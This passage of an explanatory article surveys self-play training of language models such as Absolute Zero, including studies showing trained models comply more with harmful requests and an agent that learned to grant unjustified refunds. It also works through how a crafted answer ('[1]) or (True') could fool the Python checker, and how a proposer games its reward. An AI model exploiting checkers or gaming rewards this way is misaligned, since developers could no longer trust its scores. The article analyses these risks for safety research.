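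The comparison with AZR has a different weakness. *Agent0* and *SPICE* list the same AZR scores on all ten benchmarks they share, for both sizes of model, so they are almost certainly using a single set of measurements. But their R-Zero scores differ. For the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero averages 49.1 in mathematics in *Agent0* and 45.0 in *SPICE*, which puts it above AZR in the first paper and below it in the second. Because scores can depend this much on who ran the test, a lead of a few points for one self-play method over another means little.

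*Agent0-VL* (2025) applies a similar loop to images. Its model uses tools, evaluates its own reasoning and tries to repair the mistakes it finds. Because the model also helps score its own work, it may mark its own errors as correct.

### Stories and summaries

A story has no correct answer for a program to check it against. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with a party game in which players try to identify a spy. Five copies of a model write a summary of the same report, or a story from the same prompt. Four copies see the whole text, while the fifth, the spy, sees a version with 20% of it blanked out. All five then read the results and vote on which one the spy wrote.

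The system knows who the spy is, so it can mark each vote as right or wrong. A writer's reward depends on how many votes its text attracts. With m for the number of votes, and "average" for the average among the four fully informed writers:

```
spy's reward       = −β × (m_spy − average)
writer j's reward  = (β / 4) × (m_spy − average) − λ × (m_j − average)
```

Suppose β and λ are both 1, the spy gets three votes, and one of the four informed writers gets two. The informed writers then average 0.5 votes. The spy earns −2.5, the informed writer with two votes earns −0.875, and the other three earn 1.125 each, for a total of zero. To do well, a writer has to write a text that looks better informed than the others.

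Only the votes have a right answer, although the researchers call all of these rewards "self-verifiable". The writers' rewards depend on what the voters think, and in their own outline of the algorithm the researchers call them "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". The voters can be wrong, or they can reward a text for packing in details when a shorter one would be better.

The votes still seem to track quality reasonably well. Over 100 games, OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to give lower ranks to texts that attracted more votes. Ten doctoral students ranked stories by four versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without knowing which version wrote which story. On prompts from one collection, they preferred the game-trained model to the original 80% of the time and to an AZR-trained one 74% of the time. GPT-4o had the same preferences 81.3% and 75.6% of the time. The students saw the largest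 improvements in novelty and emotion, which would be surprising if the model had only learned to add more details.

AZR is easy to beat at storytelling, since it doesn't train on anything similar. A more useful comparison is with the usual method for open-ended tasks, in which another model scores each text against a list of criteria. The game-trained model won 59.3% of comparisons with a version trained on scores from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Against a version trained on GPT-4o's scores, it won 48.9%, roughly a tie. GPT-4o appears to have judged these comparisons too, which should have favored the version trained on its scores. But the versions trained on scores had only 50 rounds of training, and the standard setting for the game was 100. The scores from GPT-4o cost about $900, while the game needed no outside judge.

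Keeping the judge fixed can limit how much the model improves. When Wang and colleagues ran the game with mathematics problems and stopped training the voters, the model's score on MATH500 leveled off at about 72, compared with 79.5 when they trained both roles. They think the voters could no longer tell good answers from slightly better ones. The same experiments support AZR's use of a separate baseline for each role. When the researchers compared the spy's rewards directly with the other writers', the model's average score over seven benchmarks fell to 37.5, below the untrained model's 41.4.

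Practice didn't always carry over to other tasks. Training a model on either summaries or stories improved its writing of both. But a model trained on mathematics wrote worse than the original, winning only 40.9% of comparisons on stories and between 42% and 46% on summaries, so better reasoning scores don't guarantee better writing. These models were trained with the spy game, and AZR may not have the same effect. The AZR-trained model in these tests seems to have written slightly better than its starting model.

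### Research tasks and AI critics

In August 2026, a Chinese team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University released BigBang-V1, a 35-billion-parameter model based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. AI agents wrote all of the roughly 10,000 tasks for one stage of its training, according to *35B干赢万亿参数大模型！上交大AI开始给自己造题还能自我迭代了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most of the tasks come from science, and solving them can involve searching for evidence, writing code and running simulations.

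According to the developers' description, reproduced on the model page *BigBang V1 mlx 4bit*, generator agents propose and solve problems, and critic agents judge whether the problems are correct, difficult and varied. The generator can rewrite the program that produces the tasks, so it can change its whole approach instead of changing one problem at a time. The system checks answers by computation, simulation or formal proof where possible.

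A critic can rate a task highly because it is complicated, even if it isn't useful. The team therefore trains models on different batches of tasks and tests them on real research problems kept out of training. If the critic rated a batch highly but the model didn't improve, the system adjusts the critic and the generator. This measures whether practice on a problem helps, which AZR's reward only estimates. It is also expensive, and it reintroduces a set of outside problems as the final test.

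BigBang-V1 beat its starting model on 10 of 11 benchmarks. It scored 50.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, compared with 48.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. It also improved at web research and software repair, although its training tasks centered on science. If a stronger model wrote and solved those tasks, some of the gain would be distillation from that model rather than self-improvement.

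### What is known about leading models

Large laboratories are interested in self-set problems. The bug-planting system and *SPICE* both came from Meta. While working on a hard theorem, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof can practice on problems written by a Gemini model. Bailey and colleagues point out that this Gemini model stays fixed, so AlphaProof does not train its proposer as AZR does.

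None of this shows how companies train their main products. No leading laboratory seems to have published what share of a flagship model's training consists of problems the model set for itself, or how much freedom it had in choosing them.

The evidence is better for a compromise in which people choose the raw material and software turns it into exercises. Wei and colleagues describe several collections of such exercises for training coding models. SWE-smith contains 50,000 tasks based on 128 software projects, and R2E-Gym has more than 8,000 made from past code changes, with automatically generated tests. Such collections can be very large, but they don't adapt to the solver as AZR's problems do.

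## Does training on self-set problems make a model less safe?

At step 132 of its training, while inventing a puzzle, the Llama-3.1-8B version of AZR wrote that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function that would keep machine learning models guessing. It wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and added that this was "for the brains behind the future". *Absolute Zero* calls this the "uh-oh moment" and presents it as an example of potentially unsafe reasoning.

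Most of the passage looks like an exaggerated paraphrase of the prompt, which asks for a hard I.Q. test for a "test subject". Anyone who writes a hard puzzle is trying to outsmart the people who attempt it. The phrase about deducing the output from the input comes almost word for word from the prompt for deduction problems. The passage also opens with the command "Design", as if the model were rewriting its instructions instead of announcing its own plan.

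Paraphrase is a much more likely explanation than hostile aims, although the remark about less intelligent humans isn't in the prompt and a model with hostile aims might write something similar. Hostile aims should also show up in what the model does, for example in harmful code, and the researchers report nothing of the kind, though they print only the reasoning and not the program that followed it. They mention "several instances" from the Llama model but give no rate. The model had made about 25,000 attempts at writing a problem by step 132, so several could be a tiny share. The researchers also don't say whether the untrained Llama model writes such things when given the same prompt, so it isn't clear that training had anything to do with it.

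The passage still points to a gap in the method, because AZR's rewards depend on the format, the program and the answer, but not on what the reasoning says. If the puzzle that followed this passage earned a good reward, training made similar passages more likely. AZR also has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In another printed example, a few Chinese words appear in the middle of an English solution, which is harmless but shows how loosely the training controls the reasoning text.

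The researchers list as a limitation that they did not address how to manage such a self-improving system safely. They conclude that the approach "still necessitates oversight" even though it takes less human effort to collect problems.

### Is the danger in the problems or in the rewards?

Soon after the paper came out, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked how researchers should think about a model that expands its own set of tasks. Developers normally choose the tasks and shape the rewards, but here the task generator is itself being trained. Replies in the thread, *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*, gave two different answers.

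One commenter worried about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in general. For example, researchers had found that models trained to write insecure code became more likely to advocate murder or drug abuse. The commenter imagined a proposer that discovers problems the solver tends to refuse, perhaps because they involve hacking. Training would teach the solver to answer them, and might then lead it to behave less ethically on everything else.

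AZR's reward would allow this. If the solver refused a distasteful problem six times out of eight and solved it twice, the proposer would earn 0.75, the same as for a problem that was hard to solve. The solver would lose reward for every refusal and learn to stop refusing.

Another commenter thought the trouble comes from learning from a reward signal instead of from human data, and that the model's control over its own training does not matter. On this view, all current reinforcement learning tends to make models less well behaved by default. The commenter expected methods of supervising a model from outside, such as planting test cases to see whether it misbehaves, to work about as well on AZR as on other models.

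If the danger comes from self-set problems, AZR should reduce safety more than ordinary RLVR on problems that people chose. If it comes from the rewards, the two should reduce safety by about the same amount.

The 2026 press coverage added little to the argument. No researcher discusses safety in the long WIRED passage that Slashdot reproduced, and Zilong Zheng's remark about superintelligence was about how far such training might go.

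In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) quote the passage as an unsafe pattern of reasoning that self-play might amplify from round to round. They don't mention that the model was writing a puzzle at the time, and they didn't test whether such passages become more common.

### Trained models comply with more harmful requests

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence than one odd passage. It tested four of the released AZR models, and the Qwen models they started from, on three general collections of harmful requests: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,300). It also tested the two coder models on RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious software.

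The table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after AZR training. For RedCode-Gen, it shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | |
| General, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
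| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The paper gives no error bars, but the standard errors can be roughly estimated from the number of requests in each collection. The drops on HarmBench are between 1.3 and 2.3 standard errors, so none of them is strong evidence alone. SALAD-Bench is so large that even its smallest drop, 5.7 points, is more than twelve standard errors, which chance in the choice of requests can't explain.

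The meaning of the drops is less certain, because these were base models without the safety training that companies give finished chatbots. A base model can score as safe by giving a useless answer. On HEx-PHI, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers and marked one as unsafe only if it carried out the request completely. Shao and colleagues also put the requests in Qwen's chat template, which Wu and colleagues had found made the base models worse at mathematics. If AZR training made the models better at following instructions, their safety scores would fall even if they had never been inclined to refuse.

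The RedCode-Gen result is harder to dismiss. The 7-billion-parameter coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterward, where a refusal had to decline clearly and contain no code. The model evidently had some tendency to refuse, perhaps learned from examples in its pretraining data, and lost it. One plausible reason is that AZR trained it to respond to programming prompts by reasoning and then giving an answer, and penalized any other response. Shao and colleagues don't report whether the code these models wrote would have worked as malware.

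They also reran AZR's training on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe answers drifted downward throughout, with no sudden collapse.

### Harmless practice can do this too

Shao and colleagues looked at the problems and solutions from a training run and found only ordinary coding tasks, with nothing explicitly harmful. So the forum commenter's scenario, in which the proposer writes distasteful problems, doesn't seem to have happened.

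They then tried training without reinforcement learning. They collected all the problems the 7-billion-parameter coder model had solved correctly during self-play, and used supervised fine-tuning to train the original model to imitate those solutions. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5 to 52.25, compared with 63.5 after normal AZR training. Imitating its own correct answers to harmless coding problems therefore lowered the model's score about two and a half times as much as AZR did.

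This counts against the idea that rewards are the main cause, since imitation uses no rewards. It fits earlier findings, which Shao and colleagues cite, that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. It also fits Chae and colleagues' measurement that AZR changes fewer of a model's parameters than supervised fine-tuning usually does. Shao and colleagues suggest that "optimization pressure" may be the root cause, but that term could cover almost any training aimed at a single skill.

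Nobody in these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to train the same base model by RLVR on problems collected by people and then give it the same safety tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo both started from the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so testing them on HarmBench and SALAD-Bench would be an easy first step. The evidence so far shows that AZR training makes models less safe by these measures, but it doesn't show that self-set problems are worse than problems collected by people.

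Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in safety in another self-training system, SEAgent. This model operates a computer by clicking and typing, and it practices on tasks that a separate curriculum generator adapts to its current abilities. On 140 risky tasks, the share in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. The original agent would refuse openly harmful instructions, but the trained one went ahead with a request to put a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. In one category, tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the unsafe share fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

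A model may become less safe even without any change to its parameters. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 study of agents that save and reuse records of past tasks, reports that even harmless records can turn a safe response into an unsafe one, because they consist of steps to take and so make the agent more likely to act. This technique differs from AZR, but the problem is similar, because practice that consists only of completing tasks contains no examples of when to stop.

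### Finished assistants have more to lose

Companies would be more likely to apply such training to a model that already has safety training, or to add the safety training afterward. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested the first case on small versions of Qwen (4 billion parameters), Google's Gemma (2 billion) and Llama (1 billion). All three were instruction-tuned models, already trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. The researchers trained each for 500 steps with AZR's method and, separately, with EVOL-RL, another self-training method aimed at mathematics. Before and during training, they gave the models 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection.

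During training with EVOL-RL, the share of these requests that the models refused fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for the Qwen model, from 98.7% to 75.4% for the Gemma model and from 96.2% to 72.1% for the Llama model. The results with AZR's method were similar. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

A model that refuses 70% of harmful requests complies with nearly a third of them, which is a serious loss of safety for anyone who plans to release it. Shao and colleagues found smaller drops on their three general collections of requests but about equally large ones on RedCode-Gen, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. The smaller drops are likely because the original AZR models had only traces of refusal behavior, while these assistants had safety training to forget. Two quite different methods did about equal damage, which also suggests that AZR's particular way of setting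 problems isn't the main cause. But Liu and colleagues didn't include a comparison with training on curated problems either.

All of these tests measure whether a model complies with a user's harmful request. They don't measure whether it develops aims of its own, which is what the uh-oh moment made people worry about. A model with no aims of its own could still fail HarmBench badly.

### Can developers prevent the loss?

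A simple remedy is to add safety training at the end. After AZR training, Shao and colleagues trained the general model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of answers, using a method that makes the safer answer in each pair more likely. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5 to 62.75, compared with 64.0 before AZR training. The gain is 13 more safe answers out of 400, which could be due to chance. A company would use far more than 1,000 pairs, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a full round of safety training would work. Safety training also brings human-guided data back into a method designed to avoid it.

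Another option is to protect the model's refusals during training. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In one, a separate model scored each output for safety, and unsafe outputs lost reward. Refusals then declined more slowly, but the models' reasoning also improved less.

Their own method tries to find the parts of the model responsible for refusing, and penalizes training for changing them:

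1. A tool called a transcoder translates the activity inside each layer of the model into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at any time.
2. The researchers give the original model 1,429 harmful prompts from three collections and estimate how much each feature contributes to a refusal. They keep the features that matter across all three collections, which make up between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total. They call this set the safety circuit.
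3. During training, they regularly compare these features with their original values on a set of reference prompts, and subtract a penalty for any shift.

With J(θ) as AZR's usual objective, the new one is:

```
J(θ) − λ × (shift in the safety features)
```

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version of the calculation, the penalty for a feature grows with the square of its shift, so it mainly discourages large shifts.

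To check that they had found the right features, Liu and colleagues switched them off in the untrained Llama model. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing an equal number of random features moved the rate by no more than about 8 percentage points. The chosen features matter for refusing, but they can't be the whole mechanism, because the model still refused nearly half of the requests without them.

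With the penalty, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of the harmful requests, and their reasoning improved about as much as it did without the penalty. Liu and colleagues report the same for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and for runs of up to 5,000 steps, ten times as long as AZR's.

A strong penalty also makes a model refuse harmless requests, a drawback the paper rather plays down. Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 ordinary requests and put the refusal rate at their chosen setting below 18%. An assistant that refused close to one harmless request in six would be very annoying to use. The paper also gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main results probably come from the higher value, since refusals reached only about 90% at 0.5 in a separate test on the Llama model.

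The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee that if the shift in the safety features stays below ε, the average probability of refusing a harmful request changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant that depends on the model and the number of features. But this holds only if training keeps the shift small in practice, and a large C would make the limit too loose to be useful.

Yu and colleagues propose penalizing only the problematic steps in a chain of thought. This would address passages like the uh-oh moment more directly, but it requires a way to identify those steps, and they haven't tested the idea. The more obvious experiment would be to restore the ordinary drift penalty that AZR omits and measure how much safety it preserves, but none of these studies tried it.

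Developers can also test the model as it trains. Shao and colleagues recommend, among other safeguards, an automatic safety test before each new version goes into use and a reliable way to return to an earlier one. This should work well for a decline as gradual as the one they measured in AZR. But it doesn't remove the conflict between safety and reasoning, because returning to a safer version also means giving up the later gains in reasoning.

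### Cheating the checker

A model in training learns whatever earns the reward, even if the developers wanted something else. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the reward without doing the task. AZR leaves less room for this than most systems do because Python checks the answers.

Python can only carry out the checks that people write, however, and the ones printed in *Absolute Zero* look quite easy to fool. In abduction, the system pastes the solver's answer into the brackets of a line of code and runs the line, to see whether the function returns the right output:

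```python
{gold_output} == f({agent_input})
```

Suppose the correct output is 10 and the solver answers `[1]) or (True`. The line becomes:

```python
10 == f([1]) or (True)
```

The first half of the line is false, but the whole line is true, so the solver would get full marks for a wrong answer. In induction, the solver writes a whole program, which could return an object that Python treats as equal to everything. That program would pass the hidden examples as well as the visible ones.

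The researchers don't report that any model did this, and the released code may contain further checks. A model would also have to find such a trick by chance before training could reinforce it, which is unlikely for a small model practicing short puzzles. A stronger model that knows how programmers attack software is more likely to find one, and a single success would earn as much reward as an honest answer. If the trick worked on every problem, the proposer would soon stop getting any reward, because the solver would never fail. A sudden jump in the solver's success rate to 100% would be a good warning sign.

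The proposer has milder ways to collect reward without writing useful problems. Several have already come up: copying an old program of the right difficulty, making code convoluted, and joining many claims into one long theorem. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to this kind of reward hacking by the problem generator. So far, the known cases have mainly wasted training time.

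Whether training on self-set problems could make a model less safe depends on how widely any bad habits it learns spread to other tasks. Research on insecure code gives some reason for concern, because training on one narrow kind of bad behavior led to bad behavior elsewhere. But those researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, and Shao and colleagues found no such examples in AZR's training data.

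The risk grows if developers replace Python with a model that judges the answers, as they might have to for office work or web browsing. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 cases in which the worse answer had a superficial advantage, such as being longer, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. The judges picked the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time on average, no better than chance. When given an explicit list of criteria, they picked it between 64% and 84% of the time. A solver trained against such a judge would have many chances to learn to produce these superficial advantages instead of better answers.

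Shao and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Their customer service agent remembered how customers rated its past actions. Both the agent and the customers were language models. For the first 50 rounds the agent behaved reasonably. Then it granted one unjustified refund and got a high rating, and by round 60 it had begun giving refunds whether or not customers deserved them. This agent learned through its memory, without any change to its parameters, but training a model with a reward based on ratings could have the same effect.

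### A curriculum that nobody reads

A full AZR run can produce tens of thousands of new programs, and the method doesn't include human review of them. Its filter would accept a puzzle about cracking passwords as readily as one about sorting a list.

Screening the problems for harmful content with another model would be easy and sensible. It probably would not have prevented the losses described here, because the problems were harmless. Screening would guard against the proposer drifting toward hacking or other distasteful subjects, which nobody has yet observed in AZR.

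Outsiders can't easily tamper with AZR's curriculum either, since all of its new problems come from the model. But some systems draw on outside material, such as documents in *SPICE* and web searches in *Dr. Zero*, and Yu and colleagues point out that someone could plant misleading text there. The proposer might turn that text into questions that the system stores and reuses, so a small amount of bad material could affect many rounds of training. They suggest recording where every piece of data came from and returning to an earlier version of the model if something looks wrong, but again, they haven't tested this.

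### Running code that a model wrote

A program that deletes files or contacts other computers could do damage even if the model's reasoning was innocent. With small models, such damage would most likely be accidental. For example, a program written for a puzzle about organizing folders might delete real folders.

The researchers' main protection is the list of forbidden modules. It lacks entries for deleting folders and opening files, and it doesn't ban any networking modules. It also bans only a few parts of Python's operating system module, whose other functions can remove files. The researchers describe the list as a filter on proposed programs, but their account of how the system checks answers doesn't mention filtering the programs the solver writes in induction, which the system also runs.

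A longer list would help only a little, because Python offers many ways to do the same thing. It is much safer to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can't reach anything valuable. Shao and colleagues recommend strict limits on a program's processor time, memory, network connections and file access. AZR's puzzles need no network or files, so a sandbox could block both without affecting training. AZR's researchers advise running the code on an outside service, which would isolate it in much the same way.

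Developers should also test the sandbox's isolation before training starts. AZR's puzzles have been ordinary coding exercises, but a system that invents its own tasks could eventually do things its developers didn't plan for.

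## How much human data does such training still need?

AZR's reinforcement learning used no problems or solutions collected from people. But people supplied the text and code used to train the starting model, the programming language, the three problem types, the instructions for writing problems, and the tests that measured the result.

Pretraining text is by far the largest part of the human data. In its technical report, Alibaba says it pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading eight hours a day roughly 300,000 years to read. The coder models trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, about 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% mathematics. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens.

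Over 500 steps, AZR learns from 192,000 of its own responses. If they average 1,000 tokens each, they add up to one token for every 94,000 in Qwen2.5's pretraining. Practice with checked answers is worth more than its token count suggests, but the count shows how little of the total training AZR replaces.

Alibaba had earlier Qwen models write some of the pretraining data on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The coder models also trained on programs written by an older coding model, and Alibaba kept only the programs that ran. Alibaba's report on the previous generation, Qwen2, describes mixing instructions and responses into pretraining. If Qwen2.5 had similar data, that would help explain how a base model, before any further training, could follow AZR's long instructions for writing a puzzle.

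| What people supplied | What it does in AZR |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text and code | Gives the starting model its English, Python and mathematics |
| The Python language and interpreter | Tests the problems and works out the answers |
| Three problem types, the prompts and one seed program | Determine what the model can practice |
| The reward formulas and training settings | Determine which responses become more likely |
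| Nine benchmarks | Measure the result |

The researchers dropped a fourth problem type because it didn't noticeably improve benchmark performance, so the human-written benchmark questions probably also influenced the method's design, even though the model never trained on them.

The starting model affects the final score far more than AZR does. The 7-billion-parameter coder model led Llama-3.1-8B by 24 points before training and by 31 points after both had the same training.

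Curated problems, the only human data AZR removes, may have been the easiest to do without. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on a single problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0 to 73.6, about the same score as after training on 1,200 problems. Some of that gain probably came from better formatting, as in other Qwen experiments. Even so, small models don't seem to have lacked training problems.

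### Could a language model start from nothing?

People gave AlphaZero the rules, the network's design and the search procedure, but no example games. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a Substack post by ana15, describes how the network starts with random parameters, plays complete games against itself and is updated based on the results. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in about nine hours of training.

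A chess program can learn from random play because it chooses only among legal moves, typically a few dozen, and every game ends in a result. An untrained language model, by contrast, chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000. Its chance of writing one particular ten-token program is about 1 in 10⁵². Many other programs would also be valid, but random text is practically never a valid program. In AZR, every response would get the same penalty of −1, and training would have nothing to reinforce.

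One solution is to restrict what the model can write, as the theorem-proving system Minimo did, but Minimo never learned a human language.

Another approach is to let networks invent a language. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues used a game in which one network describes a picture in made-up symbols and another has to pick out the picture. They pretrained a language model on 2 million of these symbols and then trained it on 2 million tokens of real text. Pretraining on the symbols reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by an average of 24.6% across ten human languages, but the model still needed the real text.

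No self-play system seems to have learned ordinary English starting from random parameters, and there is good reason to doubt that one could without human data. A network can discover good chess moves because the rules determine which moves win, and a model could perhaps learn Python by trial and error because the interpreter shows what each command does. But only human usage determines that "dog" means a dog, so a model needs evidence of how people use English to learn it.

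### Is human text running out?

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI forecast that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 update, they estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and predicted that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 6% of the central estimate.

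Reaching the limit would make it harder to keep adding human text to training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same point at NeurIPS in December 2024, when he compared data to a fossil fuel because there is only one internet. The limit wouldn't end progress by itself, because developers can train on the same text more than once, buy private data or have models write more text.

*Absolute Zero* cites Villalobos and Sutskever to argue that training needs a new source of problems. Their warnings support this only indirectly, because they concern text for pretraining, and a shortage of web pages doesn't imply a shortage of mathematics problems. AZR still needs all of that pretraining text. It replaces the much smaller sets of problems that developers use afterward.

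Expert-written problems are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes and ended up with 2,500 questions, or about $200 per question. At that price, a set as large as Open-Reasoner-Zero's 57,000 examples would cost $11.4 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford but a university laboratory couldn't. An AZR run of 240 GPU-hours would cost about $500 at $2 per GPU-hour.

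This comparison makes AZR look better than it should, since a puzzle about a list of numbers is worth much less than a question that stumps a specialist. Open-Reasoner-Zero's creators also didn't commission each problem, because many competition problems already existed. The cost argument is strongest for the best models, which can already solve most of the free problems. The AZR researchers add that developers of such models have no stronger model to copy from. Those developers can pay experts or find a way for the model to practice without them.

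#### Would human problems teach a superhuman system anything?

The researchers also argued that human problems may teach little to a system that surpasses people. This is more clearly true of human solutions, since a model that only imitates an expert has no obvious way to become much better than the expert. A problem can be useful for training even if its writer couldn't solve it, as long as a program can check the answer. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, and a mathematician can state a conjecture without knowing how to prove it. The theorem-proving system that kept improving for 200 rounds worked toward theorems its researchers had chosen.

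The harder task for people would be to supply enough problems at the right level. A model learns nothing from a famous conjecture if every attempt fails. A superhuman system would need many intermediate problems, and people might be unable to tell which ones would help. Letting the model set its own problems makes the most sense in that case, while people still choose the overall goal.

### The Era of Experience

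The best-known case for moving beyond human data is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, models have already learned nearly all they can from human data. They expect most future progress to come from agents that act in the world and learn from the results.

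Such agents would learn over months or years, whereas current chatbots start afresh with each conversation. They would use tools and sensors as well as text, and might plan in ways that don't resemble human reasoning. Their rewards would come from measurable results instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

AZR has the last of these features, because its rewards depend on what Python returns, but it has little of the rest. Its experience consists of separate puzzles that each end after one answer, and its reasoning begins as an imitation of human text.

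One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. It needed about 100,000 formal proofs written by people to get started, then generated 100 million more by practicing with a proof checker. That ratio supports Silver and Sutton's prediction about where most of the data will come from.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a startup in London. ana15 lists it with Recursive SuperIntelligence and Inherent Labs as companies started by former DeepMind researchers who want to continue this kind of work. Sutton has become more openly critical of language models, arguing in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they are a poor foundation because they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. On that view, AZR learns in the right way but should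 not start from a language model. So far, though, only systems that start from a language model have been able to set themselves problems on a broad range of subjects.

### What has no interpreter

A Python program can't check whether a reply is considerate or whether a summary leaves out what the reader most needed to know. People disagree about these qualities, and a model can learn what they want only from some record of their judgments.

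Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent helping a user get fit could be rewarded based on a combination of heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user's feedback could adjust the combination if the results were disappointing. This would require far fewer examples of good advice, but it would still depend on human data in the form of feedback. The agent could also raise the step count without improving the user's health.

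AZR's safety results also suggest that practice with a code interpreter doesn't preserve values a model has already learned. The simplest fix is extra safety training, which would again use human-guided data.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) presents the dependence on checking as a general rule. It ranks fields on a five-step scale by how reliably people can verify results, and counts the self-improving systems that researchers have built in each. Fields with more reliable verification had more such systems, even after controlling for how capable models already were in them. Capability made no significant difference after controlling for verification. This fits the history of AZR and its successors, which did best with code and proofs. But the pattern may only reflect that researchers start where checking is easy, and it doesn't prove that the method can't work in other fields.

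The paper's second, more provocative rule is that "No loop creates capability; every gain is imported." It recommends reporting two numbers for every result, one for how much the system amplified and one for how much it brought in from outside. This is useful for AZR, whose gain in scores should be reported alongside its pretraining data. But the general claim is hard to test. AlphaZero became far better at chess than any person, which fits the claim only if the rules of chess and the outcomes of the games count as imports, and if those count, almost anything could.

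Human data may also remain the easiest source of breadth. Web text already covers law, cooking, medicine and thousands of other subjects. The document-based system *SPICE* barely improved at general reasoning when its documents covered only mathematics. A training loop without documents would have to get that breadth from the model's existing knowledge or from some other connection to the world.

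Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), went further at a conference in October 2026. He said that AI could once learn everything from data but now has to learn from people how to solve complex problems, according to *智谱唐杰：以前AI从数据中学习，现在AI要向人类学习* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. This is plausible because finished articles and programs seldom record an expert's false starts and decisions about what to try next. The claim is also notable because Tang's company plans to have its models produce much of their own training data.

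### Could this lead to superintelligence?

Zilong Zheng told WIRED that "once we have that", the approach is "kind of a way to reach superintelligence". In the passage that Slashdot reproduces, "that" seems to mean a model that can go beyond human teaching. If so, the claim is cautious and almost true by definition, since a system that keeps learning after people have nothing left to teach it is already ahead of them in that subject.

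AlphaZero shows that self-play can produce such a system for a board game. To do the same across many subjects, a language model would have to find solutions that its starting model had no realistic chance of finding. Tests on AZR's small models found no sign of this. The model would also have to keep improving for a long time, and AZR's runs were too short to show that it can. Finally, it would need a reliable check on its answers in each subject. Python provides one, but only for problems that can be written as programs.

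None of this rules out Zheng's idea. Larger models might behave differently, and superhuman skill in mathematics and programming alone would matter a great deal. But the AZR experiments provide almost no evidence about superintelligence either way, because they started with models that were weak at competition problems and improved them only somewhat.

Another obstacle, according to Scientific American, is that AI systems have relied on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as progress. Part of this is already out of date. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The company still sees a large gap in Claude's ability to choose goals, and considers this gap the difference between current AI and a system that could design its own successor.

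#### Choosing exercises and redesigning the training

In the 1960s, the mathematician Jack Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for a runaway cycle in which a machine improves itself and soon far surpasses people (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*). The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

Whether AZR counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a long survey on a Chinese technology site, requires that a system improve itself in a lasting way and that the improved version take part in the next round. This excludes a model that only thinks longer about one question, because nothing changes for the next question. AZR meets both conditions, at least in principle, because training permanently changes its parameters and the changed model writes the next problems.

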